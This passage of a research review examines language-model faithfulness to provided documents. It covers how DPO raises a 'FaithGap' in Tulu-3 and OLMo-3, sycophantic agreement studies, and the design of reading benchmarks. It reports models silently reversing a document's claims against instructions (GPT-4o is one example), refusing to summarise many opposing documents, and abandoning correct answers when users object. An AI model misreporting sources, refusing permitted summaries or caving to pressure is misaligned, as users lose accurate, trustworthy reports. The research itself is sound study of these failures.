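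One of the judge's rules is questionable. It counts phrases such as "according to the document" as hedging, and therefore as unfaithful, though careful writers use them routinely. The rule has little effect on the results for the Tulu-3 models because hedging accounts for a small share of their failures after DPO.

### The gap after each stage of training

All 22 models had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 points. The table shows how the gap changed during training for the four models with published checkpoints.

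| Model | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in every model, and reinforcement learning then changed it by less than four points. The small change during reinforcement learning is unsurprising, because the rewards depend mainly on whether a program accepts the model's answers, and such checks do not normally reward a model for accurately reporting what a false document says.

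During DPO, Tulu-3 70B's score on opposing documents fell from 92.9% to 65.5%. Its score on confirming documents barely changed, from 97.1% to 96.7%, so it had not become worse at summarising in general. The next table shows, in percent, how it handled the opposing documents.

| Summary of the opposing document | After instruction tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 92.9 | 65.5 |
| Weakened the claim | 3.5 | 3.6 |
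| Openly labelled or corrected the claim | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Silently reversed the claim | 2.8 | 23.9 |

Before DPO, the most common failure was to weaken the claim, for instance by writing that a study "suggests" what the document reports as confirmed. After DPO, the most common failure was to report the opposite of the claim without indicating the change. GPT-4o did this when summarizing a document that concluded that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous. It wrote that the researchers had found no evidence for that claim, even though the prompt had told it to report only what the document states. A reader who hasn't seen the document can't detect such an error.

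The FaithGap counts all failures alike, so it is a poor guide to how misleading a model is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, 32.3 points, but on safety topics it refused to summarise 46.6% of the opposing documents and silently reversed only 1.3%. Refusals are unhelpful, but they are less misleading than silent reversals because the user can see them.

The confident, official style of the documents probably made silent reversals more common. When Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, they found only two silent reversals in 4,592 responses. When the prompt only asked for a summary, between 37% and 46% of the summaries were still unfaithful, mostly because of hedging. Some of this hedging may be ordinary attribution that the judge's rule penalises.

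### Which claims the models change

On contested questions, the gap was within five points of zero for every model. For Tulu-3 70B after DPO, it was −1.3 points on contested questions, compared with 63.4 on safety topics and 21.0 on facts and mathematics. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that a model changes a claim only if the claim contradicts a firm belief the model holds.

This explanation is plausible, but they sorted the claims by topic and didn't measure how confident each model was. One of the "contested" documents claims that the Armenian genocide has been exaggerated for political purposes, which many models would presumably reject. The lack of a gap might therefore have another cause, such as training that encourages models to report political and historical opinions neutrally.

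Facts and mathematics are the closest case to the knowledge conflicts in earlier sections. The gap there grew from 5.7 points after instruction tuning to 21 points after DPO. A wrong integral isn't offensive or dangerous, so a tendency to avoid harmful content can't easily explain why a model would change it. DPO can therefore make a model less faithful to harmless documents too.

Larger models generally had larger gaps, presumably because they can recognise more false claims. The gap rose from 7.2 points at eight billion weights to 26.1 at 70 billion for Llama-3.1, and from 11.6 at seven billion to 21.0 at 32 billion for the final OLMo-3 models. But size isn't sufficient, since after instruction tuning alone the 70-billion-weight Tulu-3 had a smaller gap than the eight-billion-weight version. Its gap became the larger of the two only during DPO.

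### Other tasks with the same documents

Zahraei and colleagues also asked the models to answer a question about each document, decide whether the document supports a given claim, and extract its main conclusion word for word. The table gives the FaithGap before and after DPO.

| Task | Tulu-3 8B | Tulu-3 70B | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | 6.3 → 26.1 | 4.2 → 31.2 | 5.0 → 11.3 | 12.3 → 24.7 |
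| Answer a question | 26.3 → 23.2 | 13.0 → 35.1 | 3.6 → 6.9 | 3.8 → 14.8 |
| Judge support | 28.2 → 31.4 | 34.1 → 37.5 | 1.4 → 5.8 | 3.7 → 22.8 |
| Extract the conclusion | 1.2 → 12.1 | 1.0 → 2.5 | 6.7 → 3.8 | 6.3 → 5.7 |

The gap also appears in tasks other than summarising, but the effect of DPO depends on the task. When Tulu-3 8B answered questions, its gap was already 26.3 points after instruction tuning, and DPO reduced it slightly. Both Tulu-3 models also had large gaps before DPO when they judged whether a document supported a claim. Perhaps the models had learned to summarise by staying close to the document's wording, which hid a tendency to answer from memory that other tasks exposed. If so, DPO did less to create that tendency than the summary results suggest.

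The question prompt also told the models to report only what the document says, so an unclear request doesn't explain the failures. A similar instruction in the summary prompt had mixed effects. It raised GPT-4o's faithfulness on opposing documents from 78.6% to 96.1% but lowered that of the final Tulu-3 8B from 73.2% to 68.0%. Gemma-3 12B also did worse, because the instruction not to add its own judgment stopped it from adding disclaimers. Its faithfulness fell by 26 points on documents about stereotypes, where its disclaimers disappeared.

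### Do the preference pairs punish faithful summaries?

If p is the probability that the model assigns to a response and p₀ is the probability it assigned before DPO, the DPO loss on a pair of responses is:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected))])

Here σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the training. The loss doesn't depend on why a response was chosen.

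Zahraei and colleagues propose that some preference pairs have a faithful summary of an objectionable claim as the rejected response because the summary seems harmful. A model trained on these pairs would learn to change such claims when summarizing them, and might then also change false claims that are harmless. Zahraei and colleagues don't report how many such pairs the training data contains.

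They did test the role of safety data. Starting from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, they reran the Tulu-3 training twice, once with all the data and once without the examples in which a response showed signs of safety training, such as a refusal or a warning. In the second run, they repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training the same.

| FaithGap | All data | Without safety data |
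|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| After DPO | 21.8 | 20.2 |
| Added by DPO | 12.1 | 11.5 |
| After DPO, safety topics only | 40.4 | 32.9 |
| After DPO, facts and mathematics only | 20.8 | 25.0 |

Removing the safety data lowered the final model's average score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4, but DPO still added 11.5 points to the gap, almost as much as it had with that data included. Even on safety topics, about four fifths of the gap remained. Judging by these figures from Zahraei and colleagues, safety training appears to be a secondary cause of unfaithfulness on these topics, although they call it a primary driver.

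A general preference for correct answers could explain much of the remaining gap. The filter was designed to keep responses that correct factual errors for reasons unrelated to safety, so the pairs left after filtering could still favour a response that corrects a false statement over one that repeats it. This would fit the finding that the gap on facts and mathematics didn't shrink when the safety data was removed.

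The released Tulu-3 reward model gives some idea of what the preference data favours. Zahraei and colleagues had it score faithful and unfaithful responses written from fixed templates. It scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% on safety topics, which is evidence against the data usually penalising faithful reports. On false statements of plain fact, it scored the faithful response higher only 23.1% of the time. A preference for correct answers could explain that result, but not the figure for false mathematics, which was above 80%.

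With real model outputs instead of templates, the reward model slightly favoured the unfaithful responses on safety topics, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those responses were often well-written corrections, and the reward model may have favoured them for their writing. Human or automated judges of preference pairs could easily make the same mistake if they don't compare each response with its source.

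In another experiment, Zahraei and colleagues replaced the usual DPO data for Tulu-3 8B with 1,119 pairs in which the chosen response was a faithful summary of an opposing document. In the same test, the model's gap was 6.3 points before DPO, 21.6 after the usual DPO and 10.7 after DPO with the new pairs. Changing the pairs therefore prevented most of the usual increase, but the model was still less even-handed than before DPO. The researchers didn't check how the new pairs affected its safety or general ability.

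It's also possible that DPO itself isn't the cause. Training on the same preferences with another method might have the same effect, and Zahraei and colleagues point out that they can't separate the effect of DPO from that of the preference data. They also didn't measure the base model's FaithGap, so the controlled run can't show how much of the gap began with instruction tuning.

They did include the base model in another analysis, which compared the probabilities each OLMo-3 7B checkpoint assigned to a fixed set of faithful and unfaithful summaries. On safety topics, the preference for faithful summaries dipped at the DPO checkpoint and ended below the base model's. On facts and mathematics it ended above the base model's, so later training doesn't weaken faithfulness on every topic.

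### Agreement with the user

Two other studies from 2026 tested models from the same open training pipelines and found that they often became more willing to agree with the user. A model that changes what documents claim is therefore not necessarily less willing to accept what it reads in a prompt in general.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model could answer correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected, for example with "That's wrong! Try again." The researchers counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 objections that did not suggest another answer.

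Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, used 20 personal decisions with no correct answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. In one prompt, the user asked neutrally whether Luna was the better choice. In another, the user first said they had settled on Luna. Parikh tested both options in each decision, so a model's own preference for one name would cancel out. The effect of the stated choice is how much more often the model answered yes to the second prompt than to the first.

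The table compares these results with the FaithGap for the two models that all three studies cover.

| Model and stage | FaithGap (points) | Correct answers abandoned (%) | Effect of a stated choice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B, instruction tuning | 6.3 | 11.4 | +20 |
| Tulu-3 8B, DPO | 26.1 | 7.0 | +24 |
| Tulu-3 8B, reinforcement learning | 23.2 | 5.3 | +24 |
| OLMo-3 7B, instruction tuning | 5.0 | 12.5 | +13 |
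| OLMo-3 7B, DPO | 11.3 | 31.6 | +18 |
| OLMo-3 7B, reinforcement learning | 11.6 | 33.0 | +18 |

During DPO, OLMo-3 7B became less faithful to opposing documents and much more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objected. Tulu-3 8B also became less faithful to opposing documents, but it became less likely to give in to objections. DPO therefore doesn't always make a model more deferential to the user.

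The rise in OLMo-3 7B also depends on how the user objects. When the user named a particular wrong answer, the model gave in 97.5% of the time after instruction tuning and 96.7% after DPO.

Agreement with a stated choice didn't always rise most at DPO either. In the base versions of both models in the table, a stated choice had almost no effect (+2 and −1), so most of the increase came with instruction tuning. Parikh found the sharpest rise at DPO only in the larger OLMo 3.1 32B, where the effect grew from 19 to 42 points. The effect also depended on wording. Across 106 models, a stated choice raised agreement by 24 points on average, but asking "Luna is the better choice, right?" lowered it by 7 points compared with the neutral question.

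### Where the agreement comes from

Training examples that reward flattery don't easily explain the rise in OLMo-3 7B. Blank and colleagues found only 11 conversations in the model's roughly 260,000 preference pairs in which the user corrected a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. When only one response in a pair endorsed the user's false belief, it was the chosen response just 10.6% of the time.

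The cause seems to be the difference between the models that wrote the responses. In about half the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. When users objected, the larger model abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers and the smaller one 0.6%. Training a model towards the larger model's responses and away from the smaller one's can apparently pass on the tendency to abandon correct answers, even if no single pair shows it.

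Blank and colleagues tested this by swapping the chosen and rejected responses, and the trained model then abandoned only 0.6% of its correct answers. The swap also damaged the model's general ability, so that result alone is inconclusive. But they also trained 15 models, varying which two models wrote the chosen and rejected responses. The ratio between the rates at which those two models abandoned correct answers predicted the trained model's rate well. When they trained Tulu-3 8B on responses from the same two Qwen3 models, its rate more than doubled instead of falling.

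The FaithGap could spread in the same way. Larger models tend to have larger gaps, and judges tend to choose their responses because they are better written and more accurate. A model trained on those choices might learn to change false claims as the larger models do, even from pairs unrelated to summaries or safety. This would explain why removing the safety data made so little difference. Researchers could test this by measuring the FaithGap of the models that write the responses, as Blank and colleagues did for agreement.

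### Deferring to the user but not to the document

The user's opinion and the user's document both reach the model as prompt text, often in the same message. The chat template doesn't separate them, but the wording usually shows which is which. "I've settled on Luna" expresses the user's view, whereas a pasted article shows only what its author thinks. Blank and colleagues told the model that judged their training data not to treat text a user merely quotes or pastes as the user's own view.

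Preference training can teach a model to treat what users say differently from what documents say. Suppose the preferred response in one pair uses the name the user chose, and the preferred response in another is a summary that leaves out a document's false claim about vaccines. A model can lower its loss on both pairs by agreeing with users and correcting documents, because the DPO formula does not require it to treat all its input as equally reliable.

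The two habits also differ in how the model uses its stored knowledge. It abandons a correct stored answer when it gives in to an objection, but favors its stored answer over the text when it reverses a document's claim. Testing only one habit would give a misleading picture of how much the model relies on its context.

Zahraei and colleagues found some evidence of what happens inside a model when it changes a document's claim. In Gemma-3 27B, one direction in the internal activations distinguishes opposing from confirming documents. One end is associated with words such as "according" and the other with words such as "despite" and "although", so the direction seems to reflect the difference between reporting a source and distancing oneself from it. Removing the direction raised the number of faithful summaries from 18 to 28 out of 30, though the researchers had hand-picked these cases from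 safety topics.

The two habits could reinforce each other. If a user says they trust vaccines and then asks for a summary of an article attacking vaccines, a model could please the user by softening or reversing the article's claims. None of the three studies combined a stated opinion with a document that contradicts it. Researchers could easily test this with the existing pairs of documents by adding a sentence of opinion before each request and comparing the summaries.

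## Why benchmark scores can rise while context reliance falls

Standard reading benchmarks use factually accurate passages, so a model can answer correctly either by reading the passage or by recalling the fact from training. A model that gets better at recall can therefore score higher while using the passage less.

Let r be the probability that the model answers from the context, c its accuracy when it does so, and m its accuracy when it answers from memory. If the context gives the true answer, then

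score = rc + (1 − r)m

In a knowledge conflict, only the context's answer counts as correct, so answers from memory earn nothing:

score = rc

The table applies both formulas to invented values for an early and a late point in instruction tuning.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| r, chance of answering from the context | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| c, accuracy from the context | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| m, accuracy from memory | 0.60 | 0.85 |
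| Score with true contexts | 73.5% | 82.5% |
| Score in conflicts | 67.5% | 40.0% |

The model has become slightly better at reading, much better at recall and much less likely to use the context. Its benchmark score rises by 9 points, while its score on questions where the context contradicts what it remembers falls by 27.5 points, close to the 25-point fall measured in Llama2-7B.

Most of the benchmark gain comes from the increases in c and m. If r had stayed at 0.9 while c and m improved, the late scores would have been 80.5% with true contexts and 72% in conflicts. The drop in r to 0.5 then raises the true-context score by 2 points and lowers the conflict score by 32. The true-context score changes little because c and m are nearly equal by then, so the model is about as accurate on a true passage whichever source it uses.

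Instruction tuning could raise m from 0.60 to 0.85 even if it teaches few new facts, because m also depends on whether the model gives its answer in a form the scorer accepts. FLAN's gains on questions without passages suggest that instruction tuning can improve this a great deal.

### How many conflicts a benchmark would need

A few conflicts in the benchmark wouldn't change the picture. If k is the share of conflict items, then

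benchmark score = (1 − k) × score with true contexts + k × score in conflicts

With k at 2%, the score still rises from 73.4% to 81.7%. The rise disappears when the gain on the true contexts equals the loss on the conflicts:

9.0 × (1 − k) = 27.5 × k, so k = 9.0 / 36.5 = 0.247

About a quarter of the items would have to be conflicts before this benchmark stopped rising, and more than a quarter before it fell.

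The calculation assumes that the model uses one source at a time and that r is the same for both kinds of item. A real model can combine the sources. It may also follow true passages as often as before and ignore only those that contradict its memory. Scores on true passages could not show that change, however many items the benchmark had.

### Averaging and selection

Goyal and colleagues tracked the average score on four benchmarks, of which only SQuAD includes passages to read. MMLU and ARC-Challenge questions come without a document. A GSM8K problem contains numbers the model has to read, but the model normally has no stored answer that competes with them.

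SQuAD makes up a quarter of this average. If 2% of its items were conflicts, a 27.5-point fall on those items would lower the average by 0.14 points. If SQuAD behaved like the benchmark in the example and the other three tests each gained 3 points, nearly half of SQuAD's items would have to be conflicts for the average to stop rising.

Developers also use such averages to choose training settings and decide which checkpoint to keep. Of the two checkpoints in the table, they would keep the late one. Their choice can even favour low reliance directly. On true passages, a small change in r changes the score by c − m times that amount. Lowering r by 0.1 therefore reduces the score by 1.5 points early in the example, but raises it by half a point late in the example, when memory is more accurate than reading.

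Half a point is less than the random error in most benchmarks. With 1,000 questions and a score near 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 points. The benchmark would therefore seldom distinguish two late checkpoints that differ only in r, so developers could end up with either.

### One score, many possible models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in general terms. It calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data, meaning test data of the same kind as the training data. Developers who choose only by that score get an arbitrary one of these models, and it may behave very differently in use.

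In the example, the benchmark gives one number, but the model's behaviour depends on three. All the models below score 82.5% on true passages.

| r | c | m | Score in conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 74.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 40.0% |
| 0.10 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 8.3% |

D'Amour and colleagues looked for such hidden differences in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed that sets a model's starting weights. The models' ordinary test scores stayed about the same, but their results on stress tests varied.

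They contrast this with cases where a system can get the best possible test score only by behaving wrongly. For example, one system for diagnosing skin lesions relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous, so the ink helped the system on the test images, but a new patient's skin would have no such marks.

Both problems could affect context reliance. When c and m are about equal, the benchmark score provides little information about r. When m is clearly higher, a model that ignores the passage gets the best score. Underspecification better explains why the benchmarks missed the decline in reliance than why the decline happened, because the measured decline was so consistent.

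D'Amour and colleagues connect their work to research on shortcut learning, in which a model finds a solution that works on the test data but isn't the one its developers intended. Answering a reading question from memory is one such shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues also found that building in the intended behaviour does not have to lower ordinary test scores. The models that Lee and colleagues trained with and without passages are consistent with this, since they had nearly equal general scores but differed greatly in how much they relied on the context.

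### Whether reading tests require reading

m measures how much of a reading test a model can pass without the passage. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) measured this for several popular tests by training models on data with either the passage or the question replaced by a random one.

On some tests, models scored about as well without the passage as with it. In one test built from children's books, the model reads 20 sentences and then fills in a missing word. When the missing word was a verb, one model scored 55.7% without the real passage and 52.5% with it. On one of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of simple artificial stories, the same type of model scored 91% from the question alone and 93% with the story included.

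On SQuAD, the QANet model had a word-overlap score of 79.1 on the full task and only 4.0 when given the question alone. This suggests that m was close to zero, and when m is zero, a model can't raise its score by relying on memory.

The figure doesn't apply to current language models. QANet had to select its answer from the text it received, which in the question-only test consisted of random words with possible answers scattered among them. A large language model can write an answer from memory, and it has learned far more facts in pretraining. The value of m therefore depends on both the model and the test, so it can rise over the years even if the test stays the same.

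Human reading tests have the same weakness. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) uses the term "zero comprehension" for questions that a candidate can answer from world knowledge alone.

Kaushik and Lipton recommend that anyone claiming progress on a reading test also report scores with only the question and with only the passage. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a new method is better at matching the question to the passage or improved its score some other way. They suspect that researchers have little incentive to do this, because an unfavourable comparison could make a paper harder to publish.

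Psychologists would call this a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of their benchmark's construct validity. About 61% of the benchmarks measured something with several parts, and Bean and colleagues advise developers to measure each part separately.

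They also advise testing world knowledge directly if a benchmark requires it but isn't meant to measure it, because a model may fail a reasoning question for lack of a fact. The same check would expose cases where a model can pass a reading benchmark question because it already knows the fact.

Statistical methods that combine many benchmarks may not help measure context reliance. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) tried to extract underlying abilities from a large collection of scores. With two existing methods, the main "ability" was largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns's own method separates size from ability and better predicts scores on new benchmarks. But no such method can measure context reliance using tests where the context and the model's memory lead to the same answer.

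### FACTS Grounding

Benchmarks designed to measure faithfulness might fill this gap, but their designs differ a great deal. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 1,719 prompts. Each contains a document from the web, a request such as a summary or a question, and an instruction to use only the document. Judge models reject responses that don't properly address the request, then check whether the prompt supports every claim that needs support. A response fails if even one of those claims is unsupported.

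None of the prompts is designed to create a knowledge conflict. Some documents will happen to contradict what a model learned in training, but the score doesn't separate them from the rest. When a document agrees with what the model learned, a claim drawn from training still counts as supported. The test does catch claims that are absent from the document, even true ones, such as the year in the summary about the London election.

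Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen the documents in pretraining, but argue that the test is still useful because the requests are new and people often use language models to answer new questions about familiar documents. This is a good defence of the test as a measure of unsupported claims, but memory and context are most likely to agree when the documents are familiar.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the prompts but replaced the judges, and combined the test with three others, which cover factual questions answered from memory, questions answered with a search tool, and questions about images. The table shows December 2025 results for two successive Google models.

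| Model | Average | Grounding | Memory | Search | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average of the 15 models, 6.7 points above its predecessor's, but it scored 5.2 points lower than its predecessor on Grounding, where the predecessor ranked first. The drop is larger than the margins of error, which are about 2 points for each model.

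The average hides a decline here, but the decline doesn't prove that the newer model relies less on the context when it conflicts with the model's memory. The newer model may instead have added more unsupported detail or failed to address more requests. A large gain in Grounding also doesn't always come with a large loss in memory. GPT-5 scored 33 points higher than OpenAI's earlier o3 on Grounding and only about one point lower on memory.

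Scores from the two versions of the test aren't comparable because different judges graded them. The top score on the first leaderboard, published by Google DeepMind (2024), was 83.6%.

The judges make many mistakes. On 320 responses that people had also rated, the two new judges agreed with the human verdict 76% and 72% of the time. A judge that accepted every response would have agreed about 80% of the time, since most of the responses were supported. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported responses. Overall agreement can hide failures on the less common unsupported responses, just as a model can score well on a benchmark with 2% conflicts while failing nearly all of them.

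### FaithEval

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, do include deliberate conflicts. Their benchmark has three parts:

| Part | Items | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | about 2,400 | Answer "unknown", because the context lacks the answer |
| Inconsistent | 1,500 | Answer "conflict", because two documents disagree |
| Counterfactual | about 1,000 | Give the context's answer, although it is false |

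Only the counterfactual part directly tests whether a model follows the context over its memory. It makes up about a fifth of the benchmark, which has 4,992 items according to *aiXamine* (2025). The unanswerable part tests something related, because a model fails if it answers from memory when the document doesn't contain the answer. The inconsistent part tests whether the model detects a disagreement between documents, regardless of what it remembers.

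The counterfactual questions come from ARC-Challenge, one of the four benchmarks that Goyal and colleagues averaged. The test normally has no passages. Ming and colleagues had a language model write a passage supporting a false answer to each question, for example that a tree branch floats because wood is magnetic. They told the models being tested to use only the information in the context.

GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage. With the false passages, it gave the supported answer only 47.5% of the time, while people did so 95% of the time on a sample. If GPT-4o could find the supported answers as reliably as people, c would be 0.95 and r would be 0.475 / 0.95, or 0.5. This estimate is rough because nobody has measured c for GPT-4o on these passages, but it shows that a model can score nearly perfectly on ARC-Challenge while following the context only half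 the time.

These results cover 18 chat models available by September 2024, so they don't show how well current models do. They also can't show the effect of instruction tuning, because Ming and colleagues left out base models after chat models did much better in early trials. The base models could have done badly in those trials merely because they didn't follow the instructions about how to answer.

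A combined FaithEval score can also be high when reliance on context is low. OpenAI's GPT-4 models averaged 89% on the inconsistent part, far above GPT-4o's score on the counterfactual part. Some developers omit the counterfactual part. *Thomson* (2026), a report on models for uses that include legal work, describes FaithEval as covering contexts that conflict with parametric knowledge, but uses only the 3,900 unanswerable and inconsistent items, none of which directly tests such conflicts.

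There may be a reason to leave it out, since a law firm is more likely to see incomplete or contradictory files than a document claiming that wood is magnetic. But a statute that changed after the model's training would create the same kind of conflict. Zahraei and colleagues point out that standard faithfulness tests use harmless sources and so miss the gap between agreeable and disputed documents.

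### Benchmark gains that depend on the test setting

The rise in benchmark scores is also less robust than it appears. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruct versions of models with 0.6 billion to one trillion weights. The researchers gave each model 20 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right.

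On GSM8K without worked examples, the base version of Llama3-70B solved 90.8% of the problems and the instruct version solved 58.1%. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the base version solved 95.4% and the instruct version solved 91.5%. Adding the examples therefore raised the instruct version's score by more than 30 points on GSM8K, which is one of the benchmarks in Goyal and colleagues' average.

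On Math-500, a harder set of problems, instruction tuning helped small models considerably. For example, it raised Llama3-3B's score from 29.0% to 67.2%. For larger models, the result could depend on which program graded the answers. The base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than the instruct version with one program, but only 0.8 points higher with another. For Kimi-K2, the base version scored higher with one of these programs and the instruct version scored higher with the other, by less than half a point in each case.

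These comparisons don't show that instruction tuning makes models worse at mathematics. The base models started each attempt with a different first token, while the instruct models used ordinary random sampling. Allowing twenty attempts also favours models whose answers vary a lot. The ranking could be different with a single attempt, which is closer to normal use.

They do show that a benchmark score partly measures how well a model's output suits the prompt and the marking program. In the formulas above, this affects c and m together. If the program recognised only 80% of the correct answers, every score in the example would shrink by a fifth. The ratio between the two scores would stay the same:

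conflict score / score with true contexts = 67.5 / 73.5 = 0.92 early, and 40.0 / 82.5 = 0.48 late

Learning the right answer format can therefore raise both scores, but it can't by itself make them diverge unless the format problem affects only one kind of item. For example, a model might refuse to answer when the passage looks false.

### Reporting that would reveal the split

Three scores on the same questions would be enough to separate the three quantities in the example. Developers would test the model without a passage, with the original passage, and with a version of the passage altered to support a different answer. The score without a passage estimates m, and the other two then give r:

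r = 1 − (score with original passages − score with altered passages) / m

For the early checkpoint, r is 1 − (73.5 − 67.5)/60, or 0.90, and for the late one it is 1 − (82.5 − 40.0)/85, or 0.50. Dividing the score on the altered passages by r gives c. These are estimates, because a model may follow an altered passage less often than a true one. The prompt should explicitly require the answer to come from the passage, so that a remembered answer is clearly a mistake.

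A model could raise its score on altered passages by avoiding whatever it remembers, so reporting only that score would be risky. Instructions meant for difficult contexts can also lower accuracy on ordinary ones. When Ming and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer "conflict" if the context contained more than one answer, its accuracy on normal contexts fell from 90% to 85%.

The altered set needs to be large enough to give a precise score. A 1,000-item benchmark with 2% conflicts has only 20, and a score of 40% on those 20 has a margin of error of about 21 points. With 400 items, the margin is about 5 points. Reports should include these margins, but only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

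Developers who don't want to write false passages can instead divide an existing benchmark into questions the model gets right without the passage and questions it gets wrong. In the example, the model's score with the passage rises from 77.5% to 90% on the first group and falls from 67.5% to 40% on the second. The second group shrinks from 40% of the questions to 15% as the model's memory improves, and the remaining questions are probably harder, so a fair comparison would use only the questions that the model misses without the passage at every checkpoint.

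Researchers can also delete the key fact from the passage. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with one context that contains the necessary information and one that doesn't. A faithful model should answer in the first case and decline in the second. A correct answer without the evidence suggests that the model used its memory. This test avoids any dispute over whether a model should repeat a falsehood, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on the context or its memory when both contain an answer.

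Whichever method developers use, they should repeat it throughout training, most often near the start, when Llama2-7B's reliance on context peaked. They could then keep the checkpoint with the best benchmark score among those that meet a minimum score on altered passages. With a minimum of 60%, they would reject the late checkpoint in the example even though it scored 9 points higher on the benchmark.
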